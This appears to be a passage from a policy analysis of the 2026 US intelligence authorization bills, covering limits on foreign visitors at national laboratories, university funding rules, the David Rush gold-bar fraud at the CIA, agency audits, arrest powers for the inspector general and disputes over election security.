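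A bill by Claudia Tenney, a New York Republican, is narrower in one respect, because it would cut off only intelligence money for research, development and technical support (Office of Congresswoman Claudia Tenney, *Congresswoman Tenney Introduces No Hostile ONLOOKERS Act to Protect America's National Laboratories*, 2026). The committee's wording covers any money from the program. Read literally, it could take funds from the Energy Department's counterintelligence staff at a laboratory that kept its Chinese visitors, where those staff would be most useful.

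Tenney's bill would also let the head of an intelligence agency grant a waiver, but they would have to explain it in writing and assure Congress that it created "no risk" of foreign spying. Few officials could honestly certify that a foreign visit carries no risk, so agencies would probably use the waiver very rarely.

Supporters can point to Energy Department data, reported in IANS's *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026), showing more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in fiscal year 2025. Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee called this "a systemic exposure" of the laboratories. They also cited China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges citizens to help the country's spy services. Visitors with no wish to spy might therefore face pressure to do so after returning home, which a background check before the visit could not detect.

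Much of the possible harm also comes from legal activity. In a 2022 report, the research company Strider Technologies counted 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Some went on to work on subjects such as hypersonic flight and warheads that penetrate deep underground. They mostly took back experience, which security searches cannot detect.

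The ban addresses the publicly documented crimes at the laboratories less well. Peter Lee, a physicist, pleaded guilty in 1997 to giving Chinese scientists classified information during a visit to China while he worked at Los Alamos. Turab Lookman, who also worked at Los Alamos, pleaded guilty in 2020 to lying about his links to Thousand Talents, a Chinese program that recruits scientists abroad. Both men were American citizens, so a ban on foreign visitors would not have affected them.

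Since April 2025, the defense policy law has already kept most citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea out of the nonpublic areas of the three nuclear weapons laboratories, unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. The House bill would therefore matter most at the other 14 national laboratories. Each would have to weigh its intelligence contracts against its foreign researchers. Fermilab, which studies particle physics with partners from dozens of countries, might do without intelligence money. Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest, which do more national security work, would have a harder choice.

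AI increases the drawbacks of that choice, because the laboratories' supercomputers are central to the government's plans for using AI in science and many AI researchers are Chinese. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among those working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. These figures mainly describe universities and companies, so the share at the laboratories could be quite different.

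The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University found in 2022 that about 90 percent of Chinese citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering between 2000 and 2015 were still living in the United States in 2017. If the laboratories turn such graduates away, some will go to American companies, which does the United States little harm. Others will take their training to China, the outcome the ban is meant to prevent.

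### Universities with Chinese partners

The bill would also prohibit intelligence funding for universities with ties to "specified PRC-linked entities." Pat Fallon, a Texas Republican on the committee, had introduced a detailed version in June, which the U.S. House of Representatives' *Espionage Prevention Act* (2026) sets out in full. It names four kinds of partner:

- **Confucius Institutes**, which the bill defines as any cultural institute funded by the Chinese government
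- companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which has included the drone maker DJI and the internet company Tencent
- the Thousand Talents program
- Chinese universities "of concern", a category with nine separate tests. A university falls into it by supporting any Chinese police or defense body, for example, or by having an affiliation with the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

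A university would lose all intelligence funding if it had any contract or agreement with one of these partners, or had received a gift from one, no matter how small. For example, a music department's exchange agreement could end a computer science department's research grant. The university would become eligible again as soon as it ended the relationship.

The ban in Fallon's bill would start with the first fiscal year that begins at least 12 months after enactment, so if the bill became law in December 2026, the ban would take effect in October 2028. The DNI could waive it for up to a year at a time if the university had strong safeguards and the DNI found that the relationship either served US national security or posed no direct or indirect risk. This waiver would be easier to use than Tenney's because a relationship that carries some risk could still qualify if it served national security.

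Mizell (2026), in *House bill would strip federal funding from colleges*, lists the programs at stake, including grants from IARPA (the agencies' research arm) and scholarships that bring students into intelligence work. Fallon argued that people at these universities could steal "highly sensitive research" and take it to Beijing.

Some cases support him. Ji Chaoqun came to Chicago to study engineering and collected background information for Chinese intelligence on American engineers and scientists it might recruit. He later joined the US Army Reserve, and a judge sentenced him to eight years in prison in 2023. Charles Lieber, the head of Harvard's chemistry department, hid his paid work for a university in Wuhan and his role in Thousand Talents. A jury convicted him in 2021 of lying to investigators and of tax offenses, though prosecutors never accused him of spying.

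Fallon's bill might have missed both Ji, who was a student, and Lieber, who made his arrangement without Harvard's knowledge. The bill defines a relationship as something the institution has entered into, so a professor's secret contract might not count. Its definition of Thousand Talents is also flawed because it covers programs run by China's industry ministry, but the Communist Party's personnel department oversaw the original program.

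Universities would also have to work out which Chinese partners are "of concern," because Fallon's bill does not require anyone to publish a list. The fiscal 2026 defense act may help. It requires an updated list of Chinese universities that do military research, according to the Association of American Universities' summary, *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*.

The scientists' main objection is that broad suspicion drives away honest people. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022 and was meant to protect American research, brought several cases against academics that collapsed. Prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, after concluding that they could not prove them. For *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States and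 found that 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. The survey measures fear of prosecution more than the effect of funding rules, and scientists who think about leaving may still stay, but the initiative gave some of them a reason to go.

The House Select Committee on China's *How to Stop China’s Theft of Taxpayer-Funded Research* (2026) rejects the arguments against tighter rules, citing the committee's investigations, federal enforcement actions and inspectors general's findings. Republicans disagree on how far to go. Fallon told Fox News that he would support ending student visas for Chinese nationals, more than 260,000 of whom studied in the United States in 2024–25. President Trump has defended admitting them, saying that many "want to stay here."

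### Would vetting work as well as a ban?

The alternative is to judge each person and project. At a national laboratory, a staff member sponsors the visitor, officials check visitors from sensitive countries against government records, and the laboratory writes a plan that limits which rooms, computers and subjects the visitor can access. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, recommended a similar approach for universities in a 2019 report. Researchers would disclose their foreign commitments, and the government would keep basic research open, using classification where secrecy is necessary.

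To compare the two approaches, officials could track security incidents, unfilled jobs, departures and canceled projects at the weapons laboratories and the other 14 laboratories before and after April 2025, when the ban at the weapons laboratories began. They should compare how much each group changed, because the weapons laboratories were always more restricted. Counting spies caught will not settle which approach is better, since a laboratory that finds none may have excellent security or very poor detection.

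The comparison would have to include hacking and the recruitment of American staff. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, has collected 224 publicly reported cases of Chinese espionage against the United States since 2000, and nearly half involved hacking. If a ban reduced thefts by visitors but break-ins to the laboratories' networks rose by as much, the ban would have achieved little.

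Vetting can be tested more directly. Reviewers could receive old applications from people who later stole research, mixed with many from people who did not, without knowing which were which. If they flagged most of the thieves and few of the others, individual checks would look like a better policy than a ban. If the thieves' files looked like everyone else's, the argument for a ban would be much stronger, at least for the most sensitive subjects. Few thieves are known, so the results would be rough. Nobody appears to have published such a test, and the committee's summary includes no request for one.

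Until someone does, a ban limited to sensitive facilities seems easier to justify than one that covers a whole laboratory or university, because a theft from those facilities would do the most damage and fewer researchers need access to them.

### Former officials who lobby for adversaries

The bill would bar certain former officials from representing "foreign adversary-linked entities" before the US government for 10 years. According to the office of Rep. Ronny Jackson, whose amendment added the restriction, it would apply to former officials who needed Senate confirmation and to entities that a foreign adversary controls. Only a small group of former officials would be covered, such as former directors of the CIA and the NSA. Neither account describes a waiver.

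Since 2022, the law has permanently barred people who held sensitive intelligence jobs from working for the Chinese or Russian government on national security matters. The new rule would mostly extend the restrictions to ordinary commercial lobbying. For example, it would stop a former CIA director from asking the Treasury to ease sanctions on a Chinese state shipbuilder. It would do little about espionage. Kevin Mallory and Jerry Chun Shing Lee, former CIA officers who went to prison in 2019 for conspiring to give secrets to China, had never held Senate-confirmed posts, and they met their handlers in secret.

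Fox News describes proposals from other members of Congress that go further, with a lifetime ban for Senate-confirmed officials from any department. A lifetime ban would be simpler to enforce, but most of the benefit probably comes in the first 10 years, because a former official's contacts and inside knowledge lose value over time.

A bigger gap concerns people who never held high office. According to IANS's *US lawmakers seek China intelligence work ban* (2026), a bipartisan group of lawmakers told the Commerce Department in August that China's and Russia's civilian intelligence agencies can still legally hire American consultants. In 2022, Congress authorized export controls to stop this, but the department has not fully used them. The House bill's 10-year rule would not prevent such hiring because it covers only appearances before the US government.

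### A public list of United Front groups

The United Front Work Department is the Chinese Communist Party body that tries to win over or neutralize people outside the party, including Chinese communities abroad. The U.S. Code's *Annual reports on influence operations and campaigns in the United States* already requires an assessment of how far organizations tied to the department take formal orders from Beijing. The House bill would also require the agencies to publish the names of associated entities, alongside a classified list.

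A public list could help a mayor decide whether to accept a free trip from a friendship association. It could also harm people who have done nothing wrong, since under the summary's wording an entity need only be "associated with" the department. A hometown club might qualify because its president once attended a banquet at a Chinese consulate. In 2025 a Boston jury acquitted Litang Liang of acting as a Chinese agent, although prosecutors had presented evidence of his contacts with Chinese officials, including some from the United Front. The agencies could list an entity without the proof beyond reasonable doubt that a jury needs to convict.

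The summary mentions no penalty for being on the list, but banks, universities and donors would probably avoid the groups named. A fair version would define "associated", require reasons for each listing where secrecy allows, and let a group challenge its listing.

### Hiding American officers

The bill would also establish a "Cover Enhancement Authority", which the committee says is meant to secure certain intelligence activities. Cover is the false job or identity that hides an officer's real work. Facial recognition at airports and the phone records that brokers sell have made cover much harder to maintain, which probably explains the proposal. The summary does not specify whether the "authority" is a new office or a new legal power.

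## Hidden budgets, failed audits and the inspector general's powers

The secrecy that protects undercover officers also makes it hard to check how agencies spend money. The House Intelligence Committee complains in its bill that it cannot see enough of this spending. In a passage quoted by Federal News Network, it says agencies neither document a "significant" amount of intelligence funding in their budget justification materials nor report on it adequately during the year. Public accounts do not give the amount.

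Agencies send Congress budget justification books with the president's request, explaining what each program is for and what it should cost. A statutory provision reproduced by GovInfo already requires the DNI to include standard exhibits in these books for purchasing programs above $20 million a year and research projects above $10 million. The requirement does not cover operating costs, such as travel, rent and payments to sources.

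The House bill would require an accurate cost for every program, project and activity, and would bar agencies from concealing financial information from the intelligence committees. The ban addresses only deliberate omissions, not costs an agency leaves out because it cannot separate them from others in its accounts. The committee's summary does not define concealment or mention a penalty. It is also unclear how the ban would apply to the most sensitive covert actions, which presidents may disclose to only eight congressional leaders.

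### The gold bars in Ashburn

The committee's summary cites one case, that of David Rush, a former senior CIA official. FBI agents arrested him on 19 May 2026 after searching his home in Ashburn, Virginia, where they found about 300 gold bars worth more than $40 million, some $2 million in cash and about 35 luxury watches. Prosecutors first charged him with theft of public money. According to Michigan Public's *Ex-CIA official charged with stealing millions of dollars in gold bars* (2026), the FBI said in an affidavit he had asked for the gold and a large amount of foreign currency for "work-related expenses". The FBI did not yet know what he meant to do with them.

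On 6 October Rush pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud. The Associated Press' *Former CIA official accused of stealing $40M in gold bars pleads guilty* (2026) describes two deceptions from the court filing:

- Rush invented a highly classified program to justify buying luxury property in Florida, which he intended to resell for his own profit. He had someone transfer about $145 million to a holding company and used the money to buy four properties.
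- He invented a separate "sensitive government activity" to obtain the gold.

The Justice Department puts the total loss at about $194 million, and the property money and the gold account for nearly all of it. Rush agreed to forfeit that amount, according to CBS News' *Ex-CIA official found with gold bars admits to sprawling scheme* (2026). He faces up to 20 years in prison at his sentencing on 28 January 2027.

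In his plea, Rush admitted inventing classified programs to divert the money. His lawyer had said in June that his client obtained the gold properly and never claimed to own it. Rush has not been separately convicted over other accusations, including that he collected tens of thousands of dollars for military leave after the Navy discharged him. Investigators also say he made up two university degrees and a career as a Navy pilot.

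The Washington Examiner's *Ex-CIA official stole $40 million in gold by making fake spy program* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reported that Rush had set up a fake "special access program". Even officials with the highest clearances need specific approval to access such programs.

This would help explain why a fake program can work. A finance officer who cannot find an ordinary program in the budget books has reason to refuse payment, but not if the program is supposed to be too secret to be listed there. A complete list of programs and costs, open to a few cleared people at each agency and on the committees, would give the officer a way to check that the program exists.

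Still, the ban on concealment only partly fits the Rush case, because Rush was deceiving his own colleagues and the CIA could not have told Congress about a fraud it had not discovered. He also tried to release $100 million from a government contract, so at least some of the money he sought may have belonged to a program that Congress knew about. In that case, the budget books could have looked correct until someone compared the payments with the work delivered. CIA Director Ratcliffe says that the agency found the evidence in an internal investigation and immediately referred it to the FBI.

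Regular cost reports during the year would probably help more than a general ban. The Senate bill contains two related measures, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. Section 608 would require an agency's top lawyer to notify the intelligence committees whenever the agency refers a current or former employee for prosecution. Section 803 would require the executive branch to handle intelligence budgets on secure computer systems, which would protect the figures from foreign spies but would not give Congress more budget information.

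### Why almost no agency has a clean audit

An auditor tests whether an organization's financial statements are reliable. The auditor picks a sample of payments and asks for the contract, the invoice and proof that the goods arrived. If the statements are accurate in all important respects, the auditor gives a "clean" opinion, also called unmodified or unqualified. If the records are too poor to judge, the auditor declines to give an opinion.

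Intelligence agencies have had to produce audited statements every year since 2014. Federal News Network reports that, according to the House bill, only one has received a clean opinion. The article does not name the agency, but it is probably the National Reconnaissance Office, which has publicized clean audits in the past.

The bill would require agencies to modernize their business systems so they can track funding decisions, which suggests the committee blames old software for part of the problem. If one system records a contract and another records the payment, staff may have to match the two by hand. Nine of the 18 agencies belong to the Defense Department, which failed every department-wide audit from 2018 to 2025.

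Secrecy makes intelligence agencies harder to audit. An agency may buy equipment through a front company, so the invoice carries a false name. A source who takes cash may refuse to sign for it. Auditors need clearances to see any of this. Cleared auditors and sealed records can overcome many of these obstacles, and at least one agency has done so.

The committee promises in its summary to "enforce accountability" for the agencies that have not passed their audits, but the summary gives no deadline or penalty. Congress could withhold money, as the House committee proposed in 2025 to speed up ODNI's overdue work on open-source intelligence. But an agency with less money may take longer to replace its accounting software, so it would make more sense to protect the software budget and withhold money from the agency's leadership offices.

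An agency could pass an audit while someone was stealing from it, because auditors accept errors too small to mislead readers about the accounts as a whole. The CIA's budget request was $14.7 billion, according to documents leaked in 2013, and Rush's $194 million is a little over 1 percent of that. The testing might still have exposed him, because an auditor who happened to sample the gold purchase would have asked to see the gold, and forged paperwork would not have been enough.

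### The powers in Crawford's bill

The intelligence community's inspector general, Christopher Fox, can already subpoena documents and question employees under oath. His investigators cannot arrest a suspect or search a home, so they need the FBI or another law enforcement agency for that.

Crawford set out his remedy in a short bill of his own, H.R. 9209, six weeks before the markup. U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Community Inspector General Parity Act of 2026* (2026) would apply section 406(f) of title 5 of the US Code to Fox's office. The intelligence bill probably uses similar wording, since Federal News Network describes it as giving the office the same authorities as other cabinet-level inspectors general. Under section 406(f), the attorney general may authorize an inspector general's investigators to:

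- carry guns on duty
- make arrests without a warrant for federal crimes committed in their presence, or for felonies they have reasonable grounds to suspect
- obtain and carry out warrants for arrests, searches and seizures of evidence.

Normally the attorney general must first find that an office is significantly hampered without these powers, that other law enforcement agencies cannot help enough, and that the office has adequate safeguards. H.R. 9209 would exempt Fox's office from that test. The attorney general would still set guidelines and could suspend the powers if the office broke them.

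Many other inspectors general already have this exemption. They include those at the Treasury, NASA, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Railroad Retirement Board, which pays pensions to railroad workers, according to a release from the Office of Senator Grassley. Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced a matching bill, U.S. Congress' *S. 4712* (2026), on the same day as Crawford's. The Senate Intelligence Committee had approved its own bill almost three weeks earlier, and the committee's report describes no such provision.

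Rush worked at the CIA, whose inspector general is not on the exempt list and would have had a strong claim to his case. When two inspectors general could both investigate a matter, the law requires them to decide which one will, so Fox's agents might not have handled Rush's case, the only fraud the committee cites.

### The argument for armed investigators

In a House Intelligence Committee (2026) release announcing the two bills, Grassley calls the gap a loophole and argues that inspectors general should not have to work "with one hand tied behind their backs". Crawford says in the same release that the office "must be set up for success". A week earlier, Grassley (2026) had written to Fox about James Erdman, a CIA officer who alleged that the agency had retaliated against whistleblowers and refused to comply with lawful oversight. In such a case, an inspector general with search powers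 would depend less on the suspected agency's cooperation.

Fox (2026) wrote in *Statement for the Record* that the House committee's closed hearing on 24 June was about whether secret power can still "be made answerable to law". He argued more broadly at the hearing that an inspector general with police powers could have been the "missing institutional safeguard" in earlier periods of intelligence abuse, by finding misconduct sooner, preserving evidence and protecting whistleblowers. He also argued that the prospect of arrest would have changed officials' incentives.

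The history only partly supports him. In 1963 the CIA's inspector general examined MKULTRA, the agency's program of drug experiments on people, some of whom did not know they were taking part. He objected to the secret testing, and the agency curtailed it. But Congress and the public learned of the program only in the 1970s. Arrest powers might have helped, but the inspector general already had important facts, and the bigger failure was that nobody outside the executive branch was told.

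Speed is a more practical reason, because a suspect who learns of an inquiry can wipe a phone or move money while investigators look for an FBI team with the right clearances. The Rush case does not show such a delay, since the FBI searched his home after the CIA referred the matter. The committee's public summary gives no examples of investigations that failed for lack of these powers, which would be much better evidence.

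### Does Senate section 308 conflict?

Critics can object that a coordinating office such as ODNI should not have armed agents. The law has barred the CIA from having police, subpoena or law enforcement powers since 1947, partly because Congress feared a secret police. Section 308 of the Senate bill would apply the same rule to the DNI.

The Senate report's description of section 308 mentions only the DNI, while the House bill would give powers to the inspector general's office. The two measures therefore do not conflict directly, even though that office is inside ODNI. The CIA is a precedent, since its inspector general can issue subpoenas although the 1947 law denies the agency that power.

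But a court might read section 308 more broadly, because the inspector general works under the DNI's general supervision. A defendant could argue that an agent who ultimately answers to the DNI cannot make an arrest. If Congress passes both measures, it should state that section 308 does not limit the inspector general and that the DNI may not direct the office's searches or arrests. With that addition, section 308 would make the House proposal safer.

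### Who controls the inspector general

It is harder to judge whether the office is independent enough to hold these powers. Inspectors general are meant to be "independent, nonpartisan officials", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). But the DNI can halt an investigation by the intelligence community's inspector general to protect vital national security interests, and must then explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days. The president can remove the inspector general after notifying Congress.

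President Trump used that power in 2020 to fire Michael Atkinson, who had told Congress about the whistleblower complaint that led to Trump's first impeachment. He used it again in January 2025 to fire inspectors general across the government. The chairman of their council said the council did not believe the dismissals were lawful, according to Legis1, a site that follows legislation. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

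Fox's background adds to the concern because he was a senior adviser to Tulsi Gabbard, then DNI, before the Senate confirmed him in October 2025, according to his biography from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. In May 2025, Gabbard also moved another adviser, Dennis Kirk, into the inspector general's office, two weeks after a whistleblower reportedly first contacted its hotline. Mark Greenblatt expressed alarm at both appointments in *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter*. He was the Interior Department's inspector general until Trump fired him in 2025, so he has experience of the job and a personal stake in the dispute. Neither appointment proves that anyone interfered with a case.

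Democrats raised a similar fear in June about a separate bill to overhaul the government's anti-fraud work. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Anti-fraud overhaul clears House despite Democratic concerns over privacy and IG independence* that many voted against it partly because they expected the administration to put more political pressure on inspectors general.

An independent office with its own agents could pursue a senior official whom the FBI preferred to leave alone, but a compliant office could use them to search the home of an employee who had embarrassed the DNI. The attorney general, another presidential appointee, would control the authorization in both cases. Congress could reduce the danger by leaving Fox's office off the exempt list. The attorney general would then first have to find that the office needed the powers and had safeguards. Congress could also require prompt notice to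 the intelligence committees of every search and arrest.

### The whistleblower amendment

Inspectors general depend on employees who report wrongdoing. In May, the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 9 to 8 to reject Wyden's amendment to strengthen protections for those employees. All nine Republicans opposed it, and the committee split the same way on the location data amendment. Wyden's amendment would have changed whistleblower provisions in the National Security Act and the 2004 law that created the DNI. The committee's report does not describe the proposed changes in detail or explain the Republicans' votes.

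Wyden writes in his minority views that bills the committee approved in earlier years included the protections, some of them for five years in a row. He considers their omission a retreat from a bipartisan position.

The Senate bill does keep one protection for employees who want to take an urgent complaint directly to the intelligence committees. They must first get instructions on how to do so without exposing secrets, and an agency head who never provides those instructions can block the complaint without formally refusing it. Section 306 would have the relevant inspector general give the instructions within seven calendar days.

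Wyden welcomes this but says it leaves a serious problem, because some employees do not want the DNI or the CIA director to see the details of their complaints. An employee who accuses the CIA director of misconduct has good reason to fear retaliation. Fox says law enforcement powers would help protect whistleblowers, but an arrest does little for someone who has already lost a job or a clearance. The House committee's summary lists no whistleblower provision.

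### Betting on secrets

Both committees also want to stop intelligence staff from using secrets to profit on prediction markets, as prosecutors say a soldier did with the Maduro raid. A sudden large bet on the date of a raid could also warn its target.

| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Officers, employees and contractors | Current and former employees and contractors who hold a clearance |
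| Banned conduct | Trading on nonpublic information, or using one's position to manipulate a market | Taking part in a market on a topic related to nonpublic information the person could access |
| After leaving | No rule described | Ban lasts two years |
| How it works | Guidance from the DNI | Ban in statute; the committee also wants a DNI policy, with penalties, within 45 days |
| Exception | Authorized intelligence activities | Authorized intelligence activities |

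The Senate ban would be easier to enforce. If an analyst who reads secret reports on Venezuela bet on that country's next election, investigators under the House bill would have to show that she used the reports rather than newspapers. Under the Senate bill, they would only have to show that she had access to related secrets. But a senior official with very wide access might not know which bets are still legal under the Senate bill.

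The House bill's ban on manipulation would forbid an officer from betting that an operation will be delayed by a day and then causing the delay. The Senate committee's description does not mention this danger. Democrats also support the House measure, and the Office of Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi lists it among the provisions he helped secure.

Neither ban would cover an ordinary soldier unless he worked for one of the armed forces' intelligence organizations or as an intelligence contractor. Prosecutors also brought charges in the Maduro case under existing law. The bans would mainly give intelligence staff a clear warning and make it easier to discipline those who ignore it. Congress would also need a rule for the military and the White House to cover everyone who knows the date of a raid.

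## Election security amendments and the dispute over politicized intelligence

Both parties want to stop intelligence staff from using secret information to place bets, but they disagree about how the agencies have handled elections and domestic politics. Democrats accuse the Trump administration of neglecting foreign threats to elections while using intelligence to support false claims about the 2020 vote. Republicans say the agencies began watching Americans under President Biden.

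The *Interested Parties Memo on Election Security* (2026) from Sen. Warner's office distinguishes influence from interference, and much of the argument depends on that difference. Influence means trying to change what voters think, for example by spreading false stories or leaking hacked emails. Interference means altering ballots, vote counts or registration records. The agencies have repeatedly warned of foreign influence, but in 2024 they assessed that no foreign actor had affected votes, counts or voter data since at least January 2017.

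### The overdue reports

On 2 July 2026, 11 House Intelligence Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to William Pulte, then acting DNI, that the intelligence agencies were breaking the law. The agencies must send Congress a report on election vulnerabilities and foreign threats at least 180 days before each regular federal election. The deadline for the midterms was 7 May, but Congress had not received the report. ODNI had also not published its assessment of the 2024 election, dated 21 January 2025, although the law calls for publication within 60 days of the end of an election cycle. The committee had received only one briefing on the midterms, which was limited to staff.

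Publication was slow under Biden as well as Trump. ODNI (2023) released its assessment of the November 2022 midterms in December 2023, 13 months after the vote. But Democrats had other reasons for concern in 2026. The agencies' annual report on worldwide threats left out foreign threats to elections for the first time in nearly a decade, according to Nextgov's *Annual intelligence assessment doesn’t address foreign threats to US elections* (2026). The Record reported that when Senator Warner asked about the omission in March, Tulsi Gabbard, then DNI, replied that the report "matches the prioritization of threats".

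Some work on election threats continued. In May, ODNI assigned two officials to coordinate intelligence on them, according to Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026).

On 16 July, four days before the markup, Trump repeated his claim of a stolen 2020 election in a televised address, and the White House released declassified files on China. DiMolfetta (2026) explains in *Declassified China intelligence fails to back up Trump's false claims* that the files added detail about China's collection of American voter data but did not change the agencies' rejection of his claims. Trump said that China had acquired 220 million voter files. A foreign government can use a voter list to target propaganda, but having a copy does not let anyone change a vote.

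### The three amendments that passed

The committee adopted three Democratic amendments on election security, which CyberScoop describes:

- Jim Himes's amendment would require the agencies to publish an unclassified assessment of foreign intelligence threats to the 2026 midterms.
- Jason Crow, a Colorado Democrat, would withhold part of ODNI's funding until Congress receives the overdue reports on the 2024 and 2026 elections.
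- Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat, would protect analysts from retribution by agency leaders for working on foreign influence in US elections.

Republicans hold the committee's majority, so at least some of them probably accepted these amendments. The majority's summary of the bill omits all three.

Houlahan's amendment addresses the fear that analysts will soften findings or avoid subjects to keep their jobs. In May 2025, Gabbard dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council. Weeks earlier, the council had contradicted the administration by judging that Venezuela's government probably did not direct the gang Tren de Aragua. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicization of intelligence, while the officials' supporters viewed the dismissals as punishment for an unwelcome conclusion.

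The amendment would not have covered that case, because the assessment did not concern elections. The amendment's value would also depend on details missing from public accounts, such as who would investigate a complaint and whether an analyst could get a job back. Retribution would be hard to prove if leaders moved an analyst to another subject, or closed a whole office and called it a reorganization.

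Section 603 of the Senate bill is broader. It would write into law the agencies' existing directive on analytic standards, which requires analysts to work independently of political considerations. The requirement would cover every subject, and a future DNI could not repeal it. But the standards do not protect the analysts who meet them, so Congress would have reason to keep both provisions.

### How withholding money works

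Crow earlier offered a defense spending amendment, *Amendment to Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026*, that shows how a bill can make funding depend on a report. It provided that none of the money in that part of the bill could be "obligated or expended" until Congress received a report on Operation Southern Spear, a US military campaign in Latin America. An agency obligates money when it commits itself to pay, such as by signing a contract, so it could not get around such a condition by placing orders and delaying the payments.

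Crow's intelligence amendment is milder because it would freeze only part of ODNI's funding. Public accounts do not give the share. In 2025, the committee proposed withholding 2 percent over open-source intelligence. The same share would be about $12 million of the $591 million listed for ODNI's main account in the bill as introduced.

ODNI could ignore a $12 million freeze for months. It could spend the other 98 percent of the money first, deliver the reports in the summer of 2027, and still use the $12 million before the fiscal year ended on 30 September. Freezing a larger share would put pressure on the office sooner, but it could also interrupt the analysts' work on the reports. Withholding money also puts less pressure on leaders who already want a smaller ODNI.

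The wording of the condition matters as much as the amount withheld, because if ODNI only had to deliver a report to Congress, it could get the money by submitting a thin or wholly classified one. Crow's amendment would be more useful to voters if it required the public version of the 2024 assessment, since the agencies finished that document long ago.

### A warning after the vote

Himes's amendment was unlikely to become law before the election on 3 November. The committee approved it 15 weeks before the vote, but Congress usually passes the intelligence act in December. The House bill had not become law when Americans voted.

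Public warnings are most useful while a false story is spreading. In late October 2024 a video appeared to show someone in Bucks County, Pennsylvania, destroying ballots marked for Trump. Local officials said it was fake, and within about a day ODNI, the FBI and CISA attributed it to Russian actors. A report published months later would have been too late to help voters who saw the video that week.

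A late assessment could still help officials prepare for 2028 and let researchers compare the agencies' predictions with what happened. Congress could avoid the same problem next time by requiring a public version before every federal election, not just the 2026 midterms.

The agencies eventually produced the midterm assessment without the new law, but gave it to Congress in classified form. Matishak (2026) reported on 23 September, in *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*, that the report due in May had only recently arrived. Officials planned two more classified reports before the election and said they would release no further declassified information or warnings to the public. In 2024, the agencies had sometimes issued public statements more than once a week.

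People familiar with the unpublished 2024 assessment told Matishak that it found no evidence of successful foreign interference but did find influence campaigns by Russia, Iran and China. The most significant was a Russian effort to help Trump and hurt Kamala Harris. In September 2026, sources expected a public version soon.

Another classified assessment reached Congress in October. Himes and Warner told reporters that Russia was trying to damage the Democratic Party and voters' confidence, and that China, Iran and North Korea were also running influence efforts (Matishak, 2026, *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms*). Himes said that nothing suggested any country had "either the capability or the intent to do interference."

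No public version of the midterm assessment seems to have appeared before the vote, so voters learned of a Russian campaign against Democrats from two Democrats describing a classified document. Republican voters had reason to doubt them and no way to check what they said. An unclassified assessment from the agencies would not have persuaded everyone, but it would have given both parties the same text to debate.

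Both men said Congress's access had improved under the new DNI, Jay Clayton, according to *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Crawford arranged another election briefing for the House committee in late October.

### Fulton County and the FBI's intelligence money

The committee rejected an amendment from Raja Krishnamoorthi that would have barred the FBI from using National Intelligence Program money to investigate the 2020 election in Fulton County, Georgia, which includes most of Atlanta. Georgia counted its 2020 presidential votes three times, once by hand, and Biden won each count.

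In January 2026, FBI agents searched the county's election office and took ballots from that election. Gabbard attended the search and told Congress that Trump had asked her to be there. She also said that her legal duty to coordinate intelligence on election security gave her the authority to attend. Democrats objected that a director of foreign intelligence should not have been at a domestic search.

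Rep. Raja Krishnamoorthi argued that the FBI's intelligence staff should concentrate on foreign spies, terrorists and hackers, according to his office. His release does not include a vote count or the Republicans' reasons for opposing him.

The amendment would probably not have ended the investigation, because the FBI also has an ordinary law enforcement budget. If Congress could have enforced it, the amendment would have kept intelligence officers and their tools out of the case. Enforcement would have been difficult because the FBI's accounts do not clearly separate its missions. A reasonable objection to a complete ban is that investigators would need counterintelligence staff if they found real evidence that a foreign service had entered the county's systems. An exception for specific evidence of foreign involvement, reported to the intelligence committees, would have met that concern.

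### Two accounts of politicization

Five Republicans on the Senate Intelligence Committee, including chairman Tom Cotton, set out their party's complaint in additional views attached to the committee's report. They write that agencies under Biden engaged in "mission creep into purely domestic activities". They give several examples:

- The National Counterterrorism Center, which Congress created after the 2001 attacks to connect foreign intelligence with police work, analyzed domestic matters with no foreign link.
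- The Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office began in 2021 to write about domestic terrorism that had no foreign link. It also collected information on Americans.
- The same office took part in the department's short-lived Disinformation Governance Board, which the senators describe as an effort to restrict speech.

Biden officials saw this work as a response to the deadly threat from domestic extremists after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. They said the board would coordinate the department's work and not police speech. The department suspended the board within weeks of announcing it in 2022, after heavy criticism. The Republicans' concern is legitimate because even a well-meant program of this kind can lead an intelligence office to judge Americans' political views.

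The Senate bill would narrow the law in response. Section 609 would define intelligence as only foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and section 305 would limit the counterterrorism center to international terrorism. Under the committee's report, analysts could still respond to an attack of unknown origin or check whether a domestic group had foreign ties.

House Republicans have made a similar argument. The House Intelligence Committee promised to return the agencies to their mission "void of any bias" when it approved its bill in 2025.

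Democrats accept much of the principle but say the current administration violates it. The Brennan Center, a liberal legal institute, also argues this in *To Protect Elections, Congress Must Rein in Intelligence Agency* (2026), saying ODNI is neglecting its duty to help states guard against foreign threats and pursuing discredited theories instead. Senator Ron Wyden adds in his minority views that the counterterrorism center is expanding into domestic law enforcement under Trump. The five Republicans specify that their limits would not stop the center from helping Trump's campaign against drug cartels, because the government has designated those cartels foreign terrorist organizations.

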